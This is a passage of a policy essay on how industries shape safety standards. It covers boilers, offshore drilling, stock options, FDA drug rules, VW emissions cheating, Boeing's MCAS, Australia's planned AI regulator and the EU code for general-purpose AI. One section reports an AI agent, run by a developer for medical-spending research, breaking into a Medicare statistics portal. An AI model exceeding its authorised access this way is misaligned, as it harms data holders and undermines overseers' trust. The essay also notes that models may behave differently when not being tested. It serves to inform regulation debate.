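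Antitrust law helped here because the vote shut out a competitor that could sue for lost profits. If the makers of steel and plastic conduit had agreed on a code that was too lax on both products, no competitor would have had a reason to sue.

### Offshore drilling

The American Petroleum Institute (API) is the US oil industry's main standards body and its main lobbyist. For years the Department of the Interior turned API's recommended practices into federal regulations. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a presidential commission examined this arrangement in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report.

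On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig. Federal regulations had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and they did not cover the negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to check whether oil or gas leaks in. The contractor Halliburton had prepared cement that repeatedly failed tests in its own laboratory, and its managers let the job go ahead, apparently without first confirming a passing result. Engineers knew how to test the cement, but no regulation required them to stop when it failed.

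One industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. This can happen without bad faith, because when a committee needs nearly everyone's agreement, its least careful member has the most bargaining power over how strict the standards can be.

API also fought to keep good standards voluntary. In 1993 it published a recommended practice for managing safety and environmental risks, but from the early 2000s it lobbied against the government's efforts to make every company adopt such a system. The government made one mandatory in October 2010, using API's own text.

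API objected strongly to the commission's findings. Its director Erik Milito said the commission had cast doubt on a whole industry because of "a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). But the commission also counted 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009. From 2004 to 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission blamed differences in safety culture and regulation, though the comparison does not rule out other causes. The complaint about the lowest common denominator comes from unnamed officials, but they were criticising their own trade association.

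Liability was a weak check. Federal law capped a company's liability for spill damages at $75 million, on top of unlimited clean-up costs, while the Macondo spill cost tens of billions. The cap did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had violated a relevant regulation, so a gap in the regulations on cement made the cap harder to lose. No operator in the Gulf had to show that it could pay for a spill of this size, so insurers had no occasion to demand better cement tests from all of them. Insurers raised premiums for deepwater rigs by up to 50% only after the disaster.

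The commission wanted a separate safety body, partly modelled on the one that nuclear operators run, and insisted that it stay outside API. In 2011 API set up a Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation.

### Stock options

The dispute over stock options concerned profits, not safety, but it shows what can happen when a committee reaches a conclusion that powerful companies dislike. An option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Under an American rule from 1972, a company that set this price at the current share price usually recorded no cost. A company that earned $100 million before counting its options and gave its staff options worth $40 million could report a profit of $100 million.

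The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the accounting rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces for listed companies. Its seven members worked full time and had to leave their previous employers, so no company could fill the board with its own employees. In 1993 they proposed that companies estimate the value of new stock options and count it as an expense.

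Technology companies and large accounting firms objected that nobody could reliably estimate the value of employees' options. This was a serious objection because the standard formulas were designed for options that traders can sell at any time, whereas employees usually can't sell theirs and may lose them if they resign. Supporters of the proposal answered that zero was also an estimate, and plainly a bad one.

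The companies lobbied Congress. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge the board to drop the plan, and Senator Joseph Lieberman backed legislation that would have made the SEC approve each of the board's standards. The board dropped the plan that December. Its 1995 standard recommended counting options as an expense but let companies put the figure in a footnote, and nearly all of them did. Arthur Levitt, the SEC chairman, had advised the board to retreat, and later called that advice his biggest mistake in the job.

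After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom in 2001 and 2002, critics blamed stock options for tempting executives to inflate share prices. Coca-Cola and then hundreds of other companies voluntarily began to count options as an expense. Congress created a compulsory fee to fund the US Financial Accounting Standards Board, which had depended on contributions from companies and accounting firms. The International Accounting Standards Board required expensing in February 2004. In July the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit the American requirement to options granted to a company's top executives, but the Senate did not take it up, and the American board issued its requirement in December.

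The political consequences of refusing the companies had changed far more than the mathematics. Companies had by then spent almost a decade calculating figures for the footnotes, so estimates had become more familiar. But experts still disagreed about the best formula, and the board let companies choose among several.

### Who prevails in international committees

Büthe and Mattli, in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), looked for more general evidence on who wins. They studied the International Accounting Standards Board, and also ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together produce about 85% of international product standards. These bodies aren't required to keep many records, so the researchers surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews.

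Büthe and Mattli report in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) that European interests tended to prevail in product standards and American interests in financial ones. The United States was a major economic power in both fields, so size could not explain the difference. They attribute it to how well each side's domestic organisations fitted the international ones. The winners learned early what a committee planned to do and then presented a unified position.

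Early information matters because a draft becomes harder to change over time. An engineer can suggest what to measure at the start and meet no opposition, but two years later the same suggestion would upset a compromise between a dozen delegations. *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, a chapter of the book, notes that ISO and IEC procedures reward early involvement that nobody contests. European countries typically had a single national standards body, which could pass news to its firms and combine their views. American product standards came from hundreds of organisations, many of them competitors, so American firms often learned of a proposal late and then disagreed in public. In accounting, however, the Americans had one established board and the Europeans had no equivalent.

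The surveys covered businesses, which may misjudge their own influence and may differ from the public on what makes a standard successful. The main contrast also involves only two regions and two fields, so other differences between them could explain part of it. Still, the finding shows that the richest or loudest party does not automatically win. In an AI testing committee, a developer that supplies the first draft of a test method could gain more than one that spends heavily on opposing the last draft. A patients' group that first hears of the draft at the public consultation would be too late to change much.

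### Why some codes were stricter than others

The boiler, conduit, drilling and stock-option cases are well known because they are clear, but they are not a representative sample. Committees agree on thousands of standards, such as those for screw threads, without a lawsuit or a disaster, so these cases can't show how often an industry gets the standard it wants. They are more useful for comparing the conditions in which committees worked.

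| Case | Who bore the losses | Who could punish a weak code | Had experts settled the measurement? | Could outsiders vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Workers and neighbours, but also owners and their insurers | Insurers, and states that could refuse to adopt it | Largely; the safety margin remained a judgement | An insurance engineer and two professors could; the list shows no workers |
| Conduit | The maker of plastic conduit, and builders who wanted a cheaper product | A court, because a competitor could sue | No; the danger from fumes was in dispute | Yes, anyone who joined, including 230 recruits |
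| Drilling | Rig workers, coastal residents and the companies involved | Courts, within a liability cap; insurers had little part beforehand | Yes for cement, but no regulation required the test | Industry experts wrote the standards |
| Stock options | Shareholders who relied on overstated profits | The SEC, though Congress put its pressure on the stricter proposal | No, and it remained in dispute in 2004 | They could comment, but only the board voted |

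A settled measurement helped the boiler committee, but it isn't enough on its own. In the drilling case, Halliburton had the failed test results and nobody had to act on them. A settled measurement isn't strictly necessary either. The accounting board adopted a rough estimate of the cost of stock options in 2004 because leaving that cost at zero had become harder to defend. Developers who say AI evaluations are too immature for any threshold are making an argument much like the one companies made about options in 1994. They may be right about a particular test, but having no threshold is also a choice about how much risk to accept.

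Giving outsiders a vote does not prevent manipulation either. Of the four bodies, the electrical association had the most open vote and the most blatant manipulation. The accounting board kept outsiders from voting and protected its members from their former employers, but it still depended on Congress not to interfere.

The boiler code had unusual support from insurers, who paid for the damage from explosions and could send inspectors to check the rivets. Insurers do not currently play a comparable role for AI developers. If Anthropic's warning to its investors is right, insurers might not be able to cover the losses from an AI catastrophe, which would give them less reason to pay for thorough inspections.

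Boiler engineers also had time to write their code. ASME published it about four years after Meier's proposal, and the accounting board took eleven years to get from its first draft on options to a requirement. If five AI developers each released three major models a year, they would release 60 in four years, and the tests in the committee's first draft might be too easy for most of those models.

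## When public agencies define the test

A public agency can make its own definition binding and keep a product off the market until the maker meets it, while a committee of engineers or accountants has to persuade someone else to enforce its work. American drug regulation is the best evidence against the claim that influential companies decide what vague laws mean. In 1962 Congress gave drug makers a vague requirement, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined it over the industry's objections and won in court.

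### How the FDA defined a good study

From 1938, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show that it was safe, but not that it worked. Its application took effect automatically unless the FDA rejected it within a fixed time. Congress changed both rules in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Companies then needed "substantial evidence" that a drug was effective. They also had to wait for the FDA to approve their application, as a federal appeals court explained in *Bentex Pharmaceuticals Inc v. Richardson*.

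Congress defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, but did not explain what made an investigation adequate or well controlled. Senators expected experts to disagree about drugs and did not want the FDA to reject a claim merely because most experts doubted it. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association later argued that a drug could therefore stay on sale if a substantial number of experts believed in it.

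The requirement also covered drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938. New applications were already stretching the agency, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the old ones. Thirty panels of six experts spent two years on about 4,000 products from 237 companies, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware recounted in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). They found about 7% of the products ineffective and gave most of the others mixed verdicts such as "possibly effective".

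One of the failures was Panalba, an Upjohn Company antibiotic that combined tetracycline with a second drug, novobiocin. Novobiocin often caused rashes and liver problems, and thirty experts agreed unanimously that the combination was ineffective. Upjohn answered that 23,000 American doctors prescribed Panalba regularly and had prescribed more than 750 million doses since 1957. It also submitted 54 documents, many of them testimonials.

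This was an argument from custom, and few industries could make a stronger one. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected it in *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), holding that commercial success and wide acceptance among doctors were not, on their own, substantial evidence. Upjohn's sales did not help it politically either. Mintz (1969), writing in *Science*, described a late intervention by the health secretary, Robert Finch, that had no effect.

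In September 1969, on the day it published its final order against Panalba, the FDA published regulations defining a well-controlled study. These put thousands of older drugs at risk, and the trade association sued. In January 1970 the Delaware court, in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Finch* (1970), struck the regulations down because the FDA had not let anyone comment on them first. The FDA proposed much the same text in February. It received comments from two trade associations, fifteen drug companies and one professor of pharmacology, and issued the final version in May. That October the same court upheld it.

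Under the regulations, a study had to state its objective clearly. The investigators had to choose suitable patients and assign them to groups in a way that minimised bias. They had to explain how they recorded results and what they did to keep patients' and observers' expectations from affecting those results. They also had to compare the drug with a control, such as a placebo, no treatment, an established drug or the history of earlier patients, and summarise how they analysed the data.

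The FDA set criteria for studies but did not prescribe a trial for each disease or set a pass mark. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware called the criteria minimal and noted that a study could satisfy all of them and still be worthless, for example if the investigators chose the wrong patients. The final version of the criteria allowed waivers and gave companies time to run new studies, but did not give them the lower standard of proof they had wanted for older drugs. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court also accepted the criteria, though it held that the maker of the drug Lutrexin was entitled to a hearing.

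### What made the FDA hard to resist

The FDA's power to withhold approval mattered most. If the evidence for a new drug was weak, the company could not sell it, so every month of argument cost the company money. Panalba was already on the market, so Upjohn gained from delay. It was selling about $30 million a year of Panalba and related products, and more than 14 months passed between the FDA's first notice and the appeals court's ruling. At that rate, the delay was worth about $35 million in sales. The FDA applied the same law and standard of evidence to old and new drugs, but it had much less power once a drug was on the market.

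The FDA also had scientists who could identify a study's faults. They found that only three of the studies Upjohn relied on were even partly controlled, and listed the faults of each. A court could then defer to a specific scientific judgement, which is easier than deferring to an agency's general suspicion of a company.

Another advantage was that by the 1960s researchers widely accepted the controlled trial, in which one group of patients gets the treatment and a similar group does not. A professor of paediatrics told the Senate that doctors had trusted leeches for hundreds of years based on their impressions. Even the president of the drug company Eli Lilly, who then chaired the industry's trade association, told senators that manufacturers should have to prove that new drugs worked. In 1970 the association appeared to concede that the FDA's criteria were scientifically sound for new drugs,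 and mainly disputed whether old drugs had to meet them.

The National Academy's panels gave the FDA support from experts who worked for neither the agency nor the companies. Upjohn accused the FDA's commissioner, Herbert Ley, of having made up his mind in advance, but it was hard to make that charge against thirty outside specialists. The FDA could also build on older voluntary work. According to the FDA's history, it took over responsibility for testing standards that the American Medical Association and the publishers of drug compendiums had set.

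The companies kept a good deal of influence. They still design and pay for most drug trials, so they choose what to compare a drug with and often what to measure. The review of old drugs was also very slow. By 1984 the FDA had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as not effective, and doctors had kept prescribing many of them during the review.

The FDA can also relax its own standards. In 2021 it approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because the drug reduced deposits of a protein in the brain, although the agency's outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit to patients unconvincing. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff and Biogen had worked together. The dispute was about what the trials had to measure, as the rules on controlled trials had not changed, and Biogen had unusual access to the officials who decided what to measure.

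### A precise test for cars

The European test for car emissions was far more exact than the FDA's criteria. Until 2017, a car on rollers in a laboratory followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes and 11 kilometres. In the city phase, it took 26 seconds to accelerate from 0 to 50 kilometres an hour, which is slower than most people drive. Every manufacturer faced the same test, and no official had to decide what was reasonable.

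The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, compared official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records from about a million cars. In 2001, cars emitted on average about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory. By 2015, they emitted 42% more. People who keep fuel records may not be typical drivers, but that doesn't easily explain why the gap grew.

Much of the growth came after the European Union agreed binding carbon dioxide targets in 2009, and many governments also based car taxes on the official figures. Manufacturers had more reason to get a low result, and the test procedure gave them many ways to do so. They could pump up the tyres, test a lighter version of the car and start with a fully charged battery, and most of this was legal.

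Volkswagen went further, using illegal software that detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. Regulators' laboratory tests could not reveal this. The ICCT found it by paying researchers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The researchers published their results in 2014, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publicly accused the company in September 2015. Volkswagen admitted that the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

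Other manufacturers' diesels were also far dirtier on the road. In a separate 2014 study of 15 modern diesel cars, the ICCT found that they emitted on average about seven times the European nitrogen oxide limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. European officials were already preparing a road test to close this gap, but they still had to decide how strictly the test would apply the limit.

In October 2015, five weeks after the American accusation, a committee of officials from the member states agreed to let new diesel models emit up to 2.1 times the limit (168 milligrams) on the road from 2017, and up to 1.5 times (120 milligrams) from 2020. The European Commission had proposed stricter figures. Members of the European Parliament tried to block the deal and lost by 323 votes to 317.

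Paris, Brussels and Madrid then sued and won in 2018, but the European Court of Justice reversed the ruling in 2022, finding that the deal did not affect the cities directly enough for them to sue. Manufacturers could negotiate over the multiple through their home governments, but cities with polluted air had no comparable way to influence it.

Officials had some good reasons for leniency. Portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, and a company can't redesign an engine in a few months. Even 2.1 times the limit was a large improvement on seven times. But measurement error could hardly justify the whole allowance, since officials were ready to accept 1.5 times the limit two or three years later. The exact number made the concession easy to see, and newspapers reported it the same day. It had been much easier for companies to exploit the old laboratory procedure unnoticed, because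 few people outside the industry knew how testers prepared a car.

### Boeing's engineers as inspectors

An agency can have an exact rule and the power to stop a product but still lack the staff to check whether the product complies. The US Federal Aviation Administration has to certify every new airliner before it carries passengers, but it has never had enough engineers to examine each part. American law therefore lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this programme, and a government office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

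The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor showed that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing's engineers assumed that if the software acted by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. On that assumption, the fault was not serious enough to require a second sensor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in 2019 and found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to unwanted nose movement, but not to the broken sensor that would cause it. A broken sensor also sets off other alarms, including false warnings that the plane is about to stall and that its speed readings disagree. Real crews would have to find the cause while these alarms were going off. A faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on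 an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

Boeing had some warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had not shared this with the government. Boeing also made the software more powerful during development, and some of the government's engineers did not know how much it had changed. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who answered reported what they saw as potential undue pressure.

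The aviation authority had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, so this case does not show that delegation always fails. Those employees usually know the aircraft better than any official. But they are bad at catching a wrong assumption that everyone at the company shares, because they share it too. In 2020 Congress gave the government a say in who becomes an authorised employee, and required it to review manufacturers' assumptions about pilots before it delegates work on critical systems.

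AI evaluations also depend on assumptions about people, such as OpenAI's hypothesis that laboratory skill is a main obstacle for novices. A regulator could check every virology score and still miss a mistake in that assumption. To find it, the regulator would have to ask what evidence the developer had, and perhaps run a different kind of study.

### Who talks to the agency first

Two studies of American rule-making looked at how much influence companies have over more ordinary regulations.

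American agencies usually publish a proposed regulation, accept written comments and then issue a final version. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 regulations on subjects such as workplace safety, railways and roads. They recorded whether each of nearly 1,700 comments asked for more or less regulation, and compared this with how the text changed. When businesses asked for less, the final version tended to change in that direction, and the effect was stronger when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Other groups' comments had no detectable effect.

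The study covered only regulations that had attracted few comments, so it can't show what happens when the public is paying attention. "More or less regulation" is a crude measure, since a small technical change can matter more than three deleted paragraphs. The study also couldn't separate the effect of good arguments from that of political influence.

An agency has made most of its choices by the time it publishes a proposed rule. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied this earlier stage in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), using the EPA's files on 90 rules limiting toxic air pollution from industrial plants. Before each proposal was published, the EPA had an average of 84 recorded meetings, calls and letters with industry, and 0.7 with public interest groups. For many rules, therefore, the files show no contact with a public interest group before the proposal.

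The researchers could count only recorded contacts. Many of these also have an ordinary explanation, because the law tied the emission limits to what the cleanest existing plants achieved, so the EPA had to ask companies what their plants emitted. An agency that based AI testing rules on the practices of the most careful developers would have to talk to developers just as often.

A large number of contacts with an agency doesn't prove that companies influence it. All but one of the commenters on the FDA's 1970 regulations were companies or trade associations, and they still lost on the main point. But the FDA could answer their objections with established science and outside experts. Officials who rely solely on the companies they regulate to learn what is feasible have much less reason to disagree with them.

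### Australia's planned regulator

Australia is likely to face this problem soon. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had documented the break-in internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, when it used an inbox meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and later apologised for its slow response.

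On 10 November the government announced that it would set mandatory safety standards for frontier developers and create a regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six proposed duties. Developers would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. The government has not yet published a draft law, defined "serious risk", said what an independent evaluation must include or decided which companies the law will cover. Information Age expects legislation in 2027.

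The gap is therefore still open, and the regulator might fill it as the FDA did. But it would start without the FDA's greatest advantage, the power to keep a new drug off the market when the evidence for it was too weak. The government has announced penalties for breaking the rules but no requirement to get approval before releasing a model. An Australian official would have to show that a company had broken its duties, probably while customers were already using the model. This is closer to the FDA's position with Panalba than with a new drug.

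Australia also has less to bargain with. In 1970 a drug company could hardly afford to leave the American market, but an AI developer could lose its Australian customers and keep most of its revenue. In October the parliamentary committee studying AI proposed that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That would give Australia leverage only over developers that want to train there. The government also wants the investment, and OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A developer could therefore resist the condition by threatening to build elsewhere.

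The plan is more promising on scientific staff. Officials told Information Age that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). This would keep the work with a public body, unlike the delegation at Boeing. But the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the capable people were in the plan. The committee's final report recommends more money for the institute (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). If the institute can't pay enough to attract people who could work for a developer, it may have to rely on the developers' own tests and explanations.

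No agency yet has an accepted method for testing AI safety that is comparable to the controlled trial for drugs. Researchers can run controlled trials on some questions, such as whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, but a trial can take longer than the time between model releases. An ordinary trial also can't measure whether a model will behave differently once it is no longer being tested. The drug industry accepted the science behind controlled trials and argued about which drugs it covered, but AI developers can still argue, often correctly, that a particular test is flawed.

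Outside experts could make up for part of this. The committee wants evaluators inside the developers, with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. For developers that train abroad, it suggests using the international network of AI safety institutes. That network might work somewhat like the National Academy's panels if its members examined every leading model by the same criteria and published their conclusions. In a statement quoted by iTnews, the ministers describe the institute as providing expertise "as global standards evolve". Following those standards would save Australia work, but it would also give whoever writes them influence in Australia.

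OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory incident reporting. Reporting would have helped in the Medicare case, but it leaves developers free to choose their own tests. The government's review of the break-in also proposed making it a crime for companies to fail to take "reasonable steps" to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the government will accept all of the review's recommendations. If that offence becomes law, a criminal court may have to decide what is reasonable, with developers supplying much of the evidence.

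A regulator can use the FDA's approach before the science is settled. The FDA's criteria concerned the quality of evidence in general, and most of them could apply to AI with little change. Before a test, the developer would state which danger it was looking for, how it would choose the tasks, what score or other system it would compare the results with, and how it would count refusals and cheating. Afterwards, it would report every planned result, including unfavourable ones. A developer could meet these requirements with a poor test, just as a drug company could with a poor study. But it could not choose the scoring rule after seeing the score, and outsiders could recognise a poor test more easily.

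Such criteria would still not settle how much danger is acceptable. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed a clearer answer than Australia's. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls for a regulator separate from the UK AI Security Institute, with the power to delay or prohibit a model's deployment. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. Developers would still lobby ministers, but Parliament could question the ministers about the limit they chose. The government does not have to follow these recommendations.

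## How the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was negotiated

European Union law already requires frontier developers to test their models, and officials have the power to enforce it. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", attack it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it could pose in the Union.

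Legislators did not say which protocols they meant, and in 2024 testers had not agreed on any. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear what assessing and mitigating systemic risks involves in practice. European product-safety laws usually leave such details to technical standards, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Standards take years to write, so Article 56 provides for a voluntary code of practice in the meantime. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive, that its own methods meet the Act's requirements.

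Companies could therefore threaten not to sign, which would embarrass the Commission, and the Commission could threaten to write binding rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, think the companies had already won concessions before the drafting began. *Coded for Privileged Access*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory, describes a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023 in which legislators weakened most of the binding duties planned for general-purpose AI and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. Lobbying may well have contributed, but legislators also had a good reason to leave the details for later, because a statute that listed the tests of 2023 would have been out of date before it took effect.

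### Nine months of drafting

The Commission's AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. They came from AI developers, firms that build on their models, industry associations, campaign groups, copyright holders and universities, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One working group dealt with transparency and copyright, and three dealt with safety. The AI Office appointed thirteen experts to lead the groups and write the text. It chose them partly for their independence, which included having no financial interests.

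Unlike the members of the committees that wrote the boiler and electrical codes, the participants had no vote. They sent in comments, and the chairs and vice-chairs decided what to change. Safety was not the chairs' only concern. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the overarching objective as improving the EU's internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI.

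The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024 and received 354 submissions on it. Comments closed on 28 November, and the second draft came out three weeks later. The chairs acknowledged in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that time had been short, and said they had concentrated on clarifications, details and proportionality. Another 336 submissions followed. The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025. The final code was published on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline and 23 days before the rules began to apply.

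### What changed between the drafts

Two provisions directly affect what counts as adequate testing. One concerns testing by outsiders before a model's release, and the other lists the dangers every developer must assess.

| Version | Testing by outsiders before release | Dangers that every developer must assess |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" independent expert testing | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; AI that automates AI research; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination |
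| Second draft, December 2024 | Required only in the cases that a decision tree identifies | A list that still includes discrimination, beside a second list of risks that developers need only consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Required unless the model counts as "sufficiently safe" | Discrimination moves to the second list |
| Final code, July 2025 | Required unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |

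Outside testing was probably the most disputed safety measure. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) called for "sufficient" outside testing but also invited readers to say when it would be unnecessary or counterproductive. Industry representatives answered that compulsory outside assessment would be too burdensome, unfeasible and beyond the scope of the AI Act. At least one industry respondent asked that the code accept looser arrangements after a model's release, such as outside research and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws).

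The second draft gave developers much of what they wanted. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase* explains that the draft's decision tree reserved outside assessment before release for a residual set of cases, and that the chairs added that such an assessment did not amount to official approval. Organisations worried about catastrophic risks still wanted outside assessment to be mandatory. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Dario Amodei did too, so the developers were divided.

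In March the chairs moved back towards the campaigners' position. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would require developers to obtain outside assessments by default. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the change because it made it harder for developers to exempt themselves. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, wanted a stricter rule that would exempt a developer only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They compared internal testing to writing and grading one's own exam, and pointed out that EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. They also argued that a carmaker can make its suppliers prove that their parts are safe, but a small company can't demand the same from a large developer whose model it uses.

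The final *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* exempts developers that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, much as Soder and Oueslati had proposed. It also exempts models that are "similarly safe" to an earlier one, which they had not proposed.

### Models that resemble earlier models

The idea behind "similarly safe" goes back to the first draft, in which the chairs saw less need for comprehensive measures if a new model had the same capabilities as models already in safe use. This is sensible in some cases, since a developer that releases a smaller or cheaper version of a tested model would learn little by paying outsiders to repeat every test. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face praised the effort to avoid duplicated work on derived models.

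Deciding which models count as similar is difficult. A developer has to show, among other things, that its new model performs comparably to the earlier one on benchmarks. Suppose officials accept a difference of two points as comparable and let each exempted model serve as the reference for the next. After five releases, a model could score ten points above the only one that outsiders had examined. Benchmarks that have become too easy, as two of OpenAI's biology tests may have, could hide even larger differences.

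The developer is also the first to judge whether the two models are similar, since it holds the scores and knows how it trained both. Officials at the AI Office can disagree, but they would have to notice the problem in a report and argue about it close to a release. The exemption therefore gives developers some control over how often they face outside testing, though much less than the second draft would have.

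### How discrimination left the list

The clearest evidence of successful lobbying concerns the list of risks. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should become an optional risk. The chairs made this change in the third draft, which required a developer to look for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, objected that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

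The order of events is consistent with company influence, but the companies also had a respectable legal argument. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even simple software can discriminate against job applicants or benefit claimants. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs called this definition the core of the Act's concept of systemic risk. They may have moved discrimination because they found the argument convincing, regardless of who made it.

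This argument has weaknesses, however. People can also spread disinformation and break into computers without a frontier model, yet manipulation and cyberattacks stayed on the list. An advanced model could also discriminate in new ways, for example by inferring someone's religion from unrelated details. The final code still requires developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but a developer first has to conclude that a risk qualifies. A campaigner who wants a developer to test for discrimination must therefore persuade it that discrimination counts as a systemic risk before they can discuss which tests to run.

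The code's list of dangers only partly follows what developers were already doing. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI's 2025 framework put in a second tier, and manipulation, which that framework no longer tracked. The drafters removed automated AI research as a separate danger, but this is hard to explain as a favour to industry, since OpenAI tests for it anyway.

### Precision and acceptable risk

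The third draft removed the second draft's key performance indicators, which were specific criteria for judging whether a developer had carried out a measure. This less noticed change affected how easily officials could check compliance, and it moved the code closer to an open standard. CSIS cited the indicators as one way the second draft was more detailed than the first. The chairs told readers not to expect indicators in the final version and said they had strengthened the reporting duties instead.

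Some passages became very demanding before they became vaguer. The second draft would have required developers assessing the most severe risks to put roughly as much effort into bringing out a model's dangerous abilities as into their leading research projects outside safety. CSIS cited this as an example of a prescriptive requirement and doubted that a related staffing proposal was feasible for smaller companies.

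The final chapter sets a fairly high general standard. Its first recital calls for at least the state of the art in many cases, unless a developer can conclusively rule out the risk by simpler means. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond the best practice that developers accept among themselves, so a company could not meet it merely by showing that its rivals test no more than it does.

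None of the drafts set a numerical limit on how much risk may remain, so there was none for lobbyists to remove. The first draft required each developer to define a level of risk that would be intolerable without safeguards, and the chairs asked readers whether a consensus on such levels was forming. In the final version, each developer still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but must describe and justify them to the AI Office.

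One sentence on who takes part in release decisions did become softer. Under the first draft, developers would specify when a decision would involve input from outsiders, including the AI Office, or need their authorisation. Under the final version, developers describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders' input affects the decision, so a developer can answer that it has no such process.

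On the other hand, a developer that changes its safety framework must now record what it changed and why. It must also estimate when it will build a model that reaches the next level of risk. An official who reads these documents over several years could notice that a developer relaxes its criteria whenever a model comes close to them, which would be harder to see from the latest version alone.

### Who had access to the drafters

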